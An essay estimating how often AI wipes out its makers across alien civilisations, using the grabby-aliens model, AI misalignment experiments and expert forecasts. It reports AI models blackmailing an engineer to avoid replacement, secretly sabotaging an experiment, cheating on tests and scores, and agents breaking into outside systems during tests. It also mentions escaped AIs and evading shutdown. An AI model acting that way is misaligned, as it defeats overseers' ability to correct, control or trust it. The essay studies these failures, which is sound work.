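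In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson base their argument on when we exist rather than on the fact that we exist. They model "loud" or "grabby" aliens, meaning civilisations that expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they take. Quiet aliens lack at least one of these traits. In a review with the same title, Moore (2022) calls the paper a significant advance on earlier attempts to explain why we see no aliens.

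The model's three parameters are the number of hard steps, how often expanding civilisations appear, and how fast they spread. Hard steps are evolutionary changes so unlikely that most planets never complete them in time. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly as the nth power of the time available.

Scientists first used this power law in 1953 to explain cancer, which develops when a single cell accumulates several rare mutations by chance. Moore says Brandon Carter counted six hard steps on Earth: the origin of life, bacteria, complex cells, sex, multicellular animals, and intelligence. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

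We seem to have arisen puzzlingly early, since the universe is nearly 14 billion years old but small stars will shine for trillions of years. Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, explains why this is odd even though our timing within Earth's history isn't. Life on Earth has lasted about 3.5 billion years and has perhaps another billion before the Sun boils the oceans. We should expect this if the evolutionary steps to a technological civilisation are hard, since most planets that complete them will do so late in their habitable lifetimes. By the same reasoning, most civilisations should arise around small stars, far in the future.

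Hanson and colleagues argue that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers, so a species like ours can appear only before then. They estimated the number of unlikely evolutionary steps from Earth's history, and the frequency of expanding civilisations by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which they arise. They inferred the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no such civilisations, since we would probably see slow ones coming.

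According to Moore, in a typical model run where we see no expanding civilisations, they already control 40 to 50% of the universe. We can't see them because their light has not reached us. We would meet one after about 200 million years, and by then it would hold something like a million galaxies.

### How many quiet civilisations for each expander

The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be, if expanders start out quiet. Assuming those that become expanders take a million years on average to do so, fewer than one quiet civilisation in a thousand can become an expander if we are to expect even one other civilisation ever to have been active along our past light cone. The figure must be below one in ten thousand for us to expect another ever to have existed in our galaxy, and below one in ten million for us to expect one there now.

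So either nearly every quiet civilisation stays quiet, or quiet civilisations are so rare that we shouldn't expect another in our galaxy. The first alternative doesn't imply a high f, because a species can stay quiet for reasons other than AI doom, such as dying in a war, never building superintelligence, or preferring its own planet.

An AI that replaced its makers and spread through space would also meet the definition of an expander, so becoming an expander doesn't mean that the makers survived. If such AIs spread as often as surviving makers do, the model gives the same estimates whether f is 0% or 100%, just as f made no difference to the chance of a silent sky.

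### Doubts about the model

The case for the model depends largely on a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Our early date is surprising only if we think of ourselves as drawn at random from all the civilisations that will ever reach our stage. Suppose that only 1% of these civilisations would arise as early as we did if there were no deadline, but 50% would if there were one. Our date would then favour a deadline by 50 to 1.

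SIA gives no such result. It depends on the number of civilisations that reach our stage at about our date, and adding others trillions of years later doesn't reduce that number. If anything, SIA slightly disfavours the model. If expanders already occupy 45% of space, only 55% as many civilisations can appear now as in an otherwise identical universe without them, which counts against the model by about 1.8 to 1.

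Aaronson raises a related difficulty. If expanding civilisations are coming, there may eventually be trillions of times as many experiences inside them as outside, so it is strange that ours is the ordinary human kind. He says that Hanson takes this as a brute fact and explains the rest from there. If we include all those later observers in the reference class, our position becomes extremely improbable, and SSA favours universes in which nobody ever expands, which would be the doomsday argument again.

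The puzzle of our early date also depends on uncertain biology. It disappears if planets around small stars can't support civilisations, and Aaronson accepts that such stars seem less hospitable than the Sun. Moore reports that it also disappears if there are fewer than two hard steps and planets can stay habitable for only a short time. Mills and colleagues question whether Earth's history contains any hard steps.

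A reader of Moore's review wondered whether expansion is too human an idea, and whether anyone had heard of grabby octopuses or crows. Another replied that the model doesn't assume expansion is typical, because the few civilisations that do expand will end up with most of the universe. That reply seems right about the model's logic, but expanders could still be extremely rare.

One of Aaronson's readers objected that the model explains little about our own galaxy. A rival civilisation there that spread at close to the speed of light would have crossed the galaxy long ago unless it started very recently. The only reply available under the model is that expanding civilisations are too rare for us to expect another one so close. Moore adds that the estimates depend on our being able to see the boundary between an expanding civilisation and untouched space. If the changes are too subtle for our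 instruments, expanding civilisations could be slower and more numerous, and our observations would be consistent with a much wider range of histories.

Aaronson mentions one coincidence in favour of the grabby-aliens model. Dark energy, which drives galaxies apart, makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe today and matter about 30%, but matter's share will be negligible in the distant future. An earlier attempt by Raphael Bousso and colleagues to explain the amount of dark energy works only if civilisations flourish mainly around the present. The grabby-aliens model gives an independent reason why they might. This is suggestive at best, since both explanations rely on contested ways of counting observers.

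### Who ends up with the universe

Human extinction matters less to the distant future if other civilisations are likely to settle the space that humanity doesn't. Maxime Riché examines this in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* and later posts in the series. Riché's best guess is that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used.

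That estimate depends on a controversial view about decisions. Riché assumes that when you choose, you in effect also choose for every exact copy of yourself elsewhere. On this assumption, your choice has more effect in universes with many civilisations, because they contain more copies of you, so you should act mainly as if you lived in one. In practice, this gives more weight to such universes, as SIA does. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Riché quotes, thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect, in which case nobody would recover anything.

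Riché also assumes other civilisations would do about 90% as much good with each unit of resources as we would, largely because we know too little to predict a difference. Multiplying the two figures gives about 75%. Brian Tomasik, also quoted in the post, suspects a random alien species would be less compassionate than humans, who are unusually compassionate by the standards of animals. Anthony DiGiovanni cites factory farming and genocide as evidence for the opposite view, but warns that humanity is the only example we have.

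The value of f matters here because some of the others would be AIs that had killed their makers. In one of Riché's simplified models, a misaligned AI does nothing of value with what it takes. Suppose that is true of every AI that kills its makers and of no other expander, and that such AIs spread as often as survivors do. Suppose also that humanity's own expansion has a 50% chance of being under a misaligned AI. If f is 10%, the others produce about 1.5 times as much value from their 84% as we could expect to produce from the whole. If f is 90%, they produce about 17% as much. But if our own risk equals f, the two failure rates cancel and the ratio is 84% at any f below 100%. The comparison therefore depends on how much humanity's prospects differ from everyone else's.

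Riché concludes from the 75% figure that preventing a nuclear war or an engineered plague would matter less to the distant future, and that making sure any AI we send into space has good values would matter more. Riché also suggests a "Plan B", in which developers give early AI systems an active preference against settling space. If one of these systems escaped control, it would be less likely to take resources that better civilisations could have used. The plan would achieve little if f were close to 100%, because nearly all the neighbours who got the resources instead would also be escaped AIs.

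Jim Buhler treats the expanders in the grabby-aliens model as artificial general intelligences, and argues that values that favour expansion will be over-represented among those that succeed at it.

If Buhler is right, the share of expanders that killed their makers could be very different from f, the share of civilisations killed by their own AI. Suppose f is 10%, and AIs that kill their makers spread 90% of the time while surviving civilisations spread only 10% of the time. Half of all expanders would then be AIs that had killed their makers. If the two rates were reversed, f would have to be 90% to give the same result. Even if we learned that such AIs held half the settled universe, we could therefore conclude very little about f without knowing how often each kind expands.

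## Evidence from AI systems on Earth

Engineers can run experiments on existing AI systems. These experiments cannot measure f, because none of the systems is a superintelligence and a single species built them all. But they can help us judge whether the danger is much the same for every builder or depends on how each one builds its AI.

If developers using different designs and training data all find the same failure in their systems, the failure seems inherent to the problem of building AI, which aliens would face too. A failure that appears only with certain training methods, or only at careless companies, seems to come from how the builder works.

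Comparing AI developers is more informative the more their methods differ. Suppose five developers test for a failure and all five find it. If each had an independent 50% chance of producing it, this would happen about 3% of the time. If something inherent in building AI had a 95% chance of causing the failure in all five, the result would favour that explanation by about 30 to 1. But if all five use the same method, and that method causes the failure, the result is just as likely as if the failure were inherent, so it can't distinguish a danger that every civilisation faces from a flaw in one popular method.

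### The same tests on many models

In 2025 Anthropic used the same simulated scenarios to test 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic itself. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. A model works at a fictional company as an agent, an AI that acts through tools such as email. The information it receives shows that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or blackmail the engineer.

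Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat reported rates of 65% to 96% for the leading models. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach".

That seems right, but the scenario itself may explain much of the similarity. The researchers deliberately made the models choose between failure and harm, and they wrote that real workplaces usually offer better options. All the models had also learned from human writing, in which cornered characters often turn to blackmail.

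The high rates were not inherent to this kind of AI either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures instead. In one scenario, a model working for a fictional AI company has objected to an experiment that its managers have decided to run. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models from six developers.

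Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Models much more often interfered without permission but told the team. Models from all six developers did this, and Anthropic's five models each did it in between 2 and 13 of 20 runs.

Open disobedience therefore looks widespread, while secret sabotage looks specific to certain models. But Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different version might have brought out the same behaviour in another model. A model that showed no sabotage in twenty runs could also still have a true sabotage rate as high as 14%.

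The same model can fail in opposite ways. In a scenario about a company founder who hides a payment to himself, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead his investors in one run and secretly warned them in another.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares developers by the share of their models' emails that were misaligned when the models did business with other AI agents. The share ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across individual models, but the company averages were close, at 15.2% for Anthropic, 11.9% for Google and 11.2% for OpenAI. The standard deviation among models from the same company averaged 10 percentage points, more than four times the spread between the company averages.

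Part of that contrast arises because averages vary less than the individual figures behind them. If the company made no difference, we would still expect averages of about four models to have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The actual figure was 2.2, so we see no evidence here that the company matters, though three companies are too few to rule it out. Whatever changes between versions seems to matter much more.

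A tenfold difference in AI failure rates might not change whether a civilisation survives. If a single bad act could kill everyone, and an AI had a 3.5% chance of committing one at each of 200 independent opportunities, the probability that it would do so at least once would be 99.9%. A 38% chance at each opportunity would barely increase that risk, so care would save a species only if it reduced the rate to almost zero.

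### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have studied one failure, emergent misalignment, in many more models. It occurs when training a model on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these included calls for the end of humanity.

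Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause it. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model only a score for each answer, instead of examples to imitate. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had some general notion of bad behaviour, which the training brought out.

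OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned ones. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The paper suggests that the model learned the pattern from the internet. Training on only 120 examples of secure code brought measured misalignment back to zero.

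If this account is right, emergent misalignment depends on what the makers have written. An alien AI might learn to imitate the villains in its makers' texts, but only if it learned from such texts. Without them, it would also have no heroes to imitate.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misbehaviour to ordinary generalisation from the training data, not to the model taking on a villain's character. In Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models, misbehaviour was worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning examples. The same content produced, on average, less than half as much misalignment when written as code instead of advice. On this view, an AI could repeat bad behaviour in situations similar to its training examples even if its training data contained no stories.

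The two teams also disagree about how similar misaligned models are internally. Li and colleagues found no single internal direction that corresponds to misalignment across different training data. Removing the direction they found using insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) nevertheless reports some transfer between four model families. Directions from Gemma and Qwen models reduced misalignment in other families, while those from Llama models were less useful outside their own family.

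*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the overlap. The researchers could train a model to misbehave only within the narrow task by adding an extra constraint. General misbehaviour fitted the training examples better and was more stable, so developers working separately would tend to end up with it.

Researchers also dispute how often emergent misalignment occurs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did in both training runs. Those two were among the largest, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

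Reported rates of misalignment also depend on which questions researchers ask and how they judge the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore trained eight open models on 13 datasets using the same procedure and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, with about 3,200 test items. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. However, they trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

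Careful training can prevent much of the harm. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. With GPT-4o, making much smaller adjustments during training removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no drawback.

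Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success. In most of their runs, the better a model learned the task, the more misaligned it became. They varied the pace of training and found no schedule that gave noticeably better behaviour for the same amount of learning. They also trained models on people's real answers to chemistry questions. Even the answers readers had rated highest caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more.

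### Cheating that spreads

Training by trial and error rewards whatever scores well, which sometimes includes cheating. For example, a model trained to write programs may learn to fool the tests that check them. In 2025, two teams found that learning to cheat can lead to broad misalignment. Taylor and colleagues produced it by teaching models to cheat on harmless tasks, as Domingues and colleagues recount. MacDiarmid and colleagues found it in models that had learned to cheat in the kind of training that companies use for their commercial systems.

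How far this spreads depends on the model and the task. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor's team saw little or no effect in two Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues found that learning to cheat on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly misaligned, but did make it deceive people and undermine oversight more often.

Human text can't be the only reason that AI learns to cheat. The simulated hand mentioned earlier was trained without any text, yet it learned to look as if it were holding a ball. Any species that trains AI by rewarding good results, and can't check everything, risks rewarding cheating.

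The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour may depend more on text, because people who cheat in one way often cheat in others, and human writing reflects this. Some support comes from a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which Tan and colleagues added instructions to the training data requesting the bad behaviour, so that a model producing it was only following instructions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misalignment in one OpenAI model from about 20% to 3%, although certain prompts could still bring it back.

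### Automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the most systematic attempt to reduce such failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to work on, including deception, power seeking, cheating and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, the researchers chose one small model for the agents to improve, using models from five developers in total.

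The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the result. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger AI, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, and the agents' methods beat the best human idea on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, since they could try about 150 methods while the researchers could not revise their ideas.

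Another of their experiments resembles one step in the chain of handovers described earlier, in which each AI aligns a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% in an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the step in capability was tiny, as Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had also already had some alignment training.

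These results suggest that effort matters. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt as writing, about extinction risk, that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". If so, f depends heavily on how hard civilisations try.

But people already knew how to measure all ten failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that alignment research also includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither they nor humans notice, and developers would then be wrongly confident that their next AI was safe. Chen and colleagues also caught their own agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

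### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the systems of real outside organisations during tests. Because four rival companies had the same kind of accident in the same year, they may share a common problem.

An accident like this requires both a test environment with a way out and an agent that takes it. Some of the companies had used the same testing contractor, so one setup mistake could explain several of the ways out, but not why the agents took them. The agents may have pursued their task without regard to limits, or they may have mistaken the outside systems for part of the exercise, which would be an error rather than a sign of hostile goals. To estimate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many similar tests passed without incident.

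### Sixteen models from one civilisation

The companies have more in common than a contractor. Nearly all of them train large neural networks on human writing and then refine them with rewards. Their researchers read the same papers and move between companies. Many models also learn from text that other models produced, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that misalignment can spread this way. Several of the teams that studied emergent misalignment used the same few datasets of bad code and bad advice.

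Statisticians have a standard way to discount cases that resemble one another. If n cases all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Nobody knows ρ for AI models, but if it were 0.5, the 16 models in Anthropic's test would be worth about 1.9 independent ones. A million models would be worth only two.

Every experiment on Earth concerns a single civilisation, whose own outcome is still unknown, so it provides very little evidence about how much civilisations differ. Similarly, measuring 16 siblings gives some information about height in one family, but very little about how much families differ.

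Differences between companies' results are better evidence about alien civilisations than similarities are. Developers on Earth share much more than separate civilisations would, so if their results still differ widely, results across civilisations probably will too. Civilisations may vary even if all the developers get the same result. The wide range between versions in the email study is therefore better evidence about f than the similar blackmail rates are, at least for failures that a species can survive.

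Evidence from AI systems on Earth applies to other civilisations only to the extent that they build AI the way we do. Suppose 40% of the civilisations that build superintelligence use methods like ours. If new experiments raised our estimate of how often those methods lead to extinction from 50% to 80%, and we learned nothing about the other civilisations, our estimate of f should rise by 12 percentage points.

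Other species may not settle on our methods, because our own changed within a few years. Transformer reports that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The dominant approach then was trial and error in simulated worlds, as with the programs that taught themselves Go. Training on huge amounts of human text later took over and gave models a grasp of human values that few had expected. A species that stayed with the earlier approach might face different failures.

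### What future systems could show

More varied experiments could tell us more. The table shows what we should expect to see if superintelligence is deadly for nearly all builders, if it is safe for nearly all of them, and if the outcome depends on the builder's methods and care.

| What to look at | Deadly for nearly every builder (f near 100%) | Safe for nearly every builder (f near 0%) | Depends on the builder (f in between) |
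|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods as AI becomes more capable | They stop working at every developer | They keep working everywhere, even with modest effort | They keep working for some developers and not others |
| Goals that result from unrelated training methods | Similar goals that the makers would reject | Roughly the intended goals, whatever the method | Different goals for different methods |
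| Effect of caution on failure rates | Small for the most serious failures | Small, because serious failures are rare anyway | Large, even for the most serious failures |
| AI trained without human text | The same serious failures as other AI | Few serious failures | Clearly safer or clearly more dangerous than AI trained on text |

The evidence on caution is currently the strongest. Early stopping and automated research both greatly reduced some failures, as expected under the last column. But these results are also consistent with the first column, because nobody has tested caution on an AI that could kill its makers.

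Alignment methods have worked fairly well on weaker systems, but we would expect that under all three hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. A trend across generations of models would be stronger evidence, for example if a method removed 90% of serious failures in one generation, 70% in the next and 50% in the one after. A decline at one company might only reflect a poor method, but the same decline at companies using unrelated methods would suggest that AI builders in general will find alignment harder as their systems advance.

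Nearly all capable general-purpose AI systems learned from human writing, so we know least about systems trained by unrelated methods or without human text. Researchers could train agents from scratch in a simulated world and check whether they deceive their overseers or resist being switched off. Suppose they thought such behaviour had an 80% chance of appearing if the danger is general and a 20% chance if it comes from human text. Finding it would then favour a general danger by 4 to 1. Failing to find it would be harder to interpret, because agents trained this way might not be capable enough to deceive anyone.

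## Expert forecasts and what has changed them

Expert estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from almost zero to near certainty. They bear on how common AI-caused extinction is among technological civilisations only if the reasons behind them would apply to other civilisations too.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

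*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 people's answers to a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The more worried half of respondents must have averaged between 27% and 32% to pull the mean that far above the median. Because the question combines extinction with permanent loss of power, even the median could overstate the chance of extinction.

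Answers depend heavily on who responds. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly different version of the question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) tried to persuade one another. Neither group changed the other's views much. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts a different question, about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate results for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

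| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
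| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Much of the variation between forecasts comes from differences in the questions. In the tournament, the experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, four times their figure for extinction. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe, more than five times their figure for extinction.

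Panel members on both sides said that rapid AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. If so, a species whose AI improved slowly would be safer than we are.

A 2026 study put Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Its title gives the main finding, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The models learned from human writing, including writing about this debate, so their answers add little independent evidence.

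None of these surveys asks how other civilisations fare. Soares's guess that AI destroys about a third of advanced species is only one person's.

### Individual estimates

Expert forecasts of AI-caused extinction reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

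Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects other estimates. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10 to 20%, but he told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

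These people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, whereas Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which people could survive.

Some of the estimates are more relevant than others to how common AI-caused extinction is among technological civilisations. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely, which would be as true on other planets as on ours. Hubinger's complaint that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is partly about one company, and other civilisations might have one.

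### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people with opposing views in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

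Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could state the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

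Participants also looked for events before the end of 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory, or if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reached 5%. Two AI-caused disasters of increasing size would raise it to 1.3%.

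The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and to 2% if experts agreed on a solution to alignment that should work in principle. A declared war between major powers lasting at least a year would raise it to 40%. Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds, and the sceptics would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

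The question about self-copying AI did most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned and at 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so the gap widens from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If they don't, Yael falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19.2. Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

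0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, on which the reduction is about 5%. Most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned participants relaxing if nothing alarming happens.

The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting that estimate, expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Low estimates can therefore be slow to change even when people are open-minded.

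The two groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have some severe effect within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance. They disagreed more about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

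This matters for f, which is not limited to any date. Suppose a sceptic thinks superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives, a 6% chance of destroying us. They would put the risk that it destroys us by 2100 at 0.12%, but if they consider humanity a typical builder of superintelligence, they should put f at about 6%.

### What has happened since

The questions stay open until about 2030, and none of the events that would change the groups' forecasts most has clearly occurred. The 2026 break-ins during tests come closest to meeting the terms of the self-copying question, because agents entered outside systems. But the question also requires evaluators to conclude that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and that AI would have to get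 much better at resisting shutdown to do so.

Two of the five alignment researchers, Soares and Paul Christiano, are still publicly worried. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it without more robust alignment. His warning is conditional, so his overall estimate could still have fallen. If neither has halved his estimate, the other three would all have to do so.

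Investment in AI has also grown enormously since 2023, whereas a fall to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured both groups. The policies that participants considered included a requirement to test models before release and an enforced international pause. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this was neither of those policies.

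In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, which is some reason to prefer their judgement about the pace of AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill us, since someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about what it will do.

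### Changes of mind

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. According to Transformer, the lower figure holds even if alignment research makes no further progress. Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected and is optimistic about using weaker, aligned AIs to supervise stronger ones.

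Both reasons concern how AI behaves more than how well humanity is managing it, so they could apply to other civilisations. But the good behaviour of current models may depend on being trained on their makers' writing. Suppose someone who put both p and f at 45% lowers the risk to 6.5% for builders who train their models this way. If half of all builders do, that person's estimate of f should fall only to about 26%.

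Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current safety methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, since no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over. New models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. Slow improvement may be a general feature of learning, but the cost of computing could be very different for other civilisations, and progress may not stay smooth once AI is more capable than its makers.

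The concerned participants in the institute's project had reasons more specific to Earth. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of them said governments and the public had taken AI more seriously since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. That is a good reason to lower p, but it is almost no evidence about aliens. Another of the six had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. This bears more directly on f because it concerns what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, though humans are the only such species in the sample.

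Hinton became more worried in 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He no longer thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. One of his main reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which brains can't do. This should be true of digital minds on any planet. It makes AI more likely to be capable of overpowering its makers, though it doesn't show that AI would try to.

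Some experts think much of the danger comes from how humans handle AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Greenblatt thinks humanity could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7% with heavy investment in safety and enough political will for international coordination. If either is right, p could be high even if many better-organised species survive.

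### Two questions that would separate f from p

A survey could separate the two quantities by asking each respondent:

1. Suppose humanity builds superintelligence. What is the probability that it makes humanity extinct?
2. Imagine a thousand civilisations chosen at random from all those, anywhere and at any time, that build superintelligence. How many does it make extinct? Give your best estimate and a range that you are 90% sure contains the true number.

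Both questions assume that superintelligence gets built and neither has a deadline, so the answers are easier to compare than existing estimates of p and f. A middling estimate can reflect either a belief that survival depends on local luck or ignorance about a danger that all builders share. The range shows which of these it is, as in the earlier example of two Beta distributions.

| Risk to humanity | Extinctions in a thousand | 90% range | What the respondent believes |
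|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 800 to 970 | Doom is general, and humanity is typical |
| 5% | 900 | 800 to 970 | Doom is general, but humanity will take precautions that most species don't |
| 90% | 20 | 5 to 45 | Doom is rare, but humanity is unusually badly placed |
| 50% | 500 | 5 to 995 | Nearly all builders share one fate, but it is unclear which |
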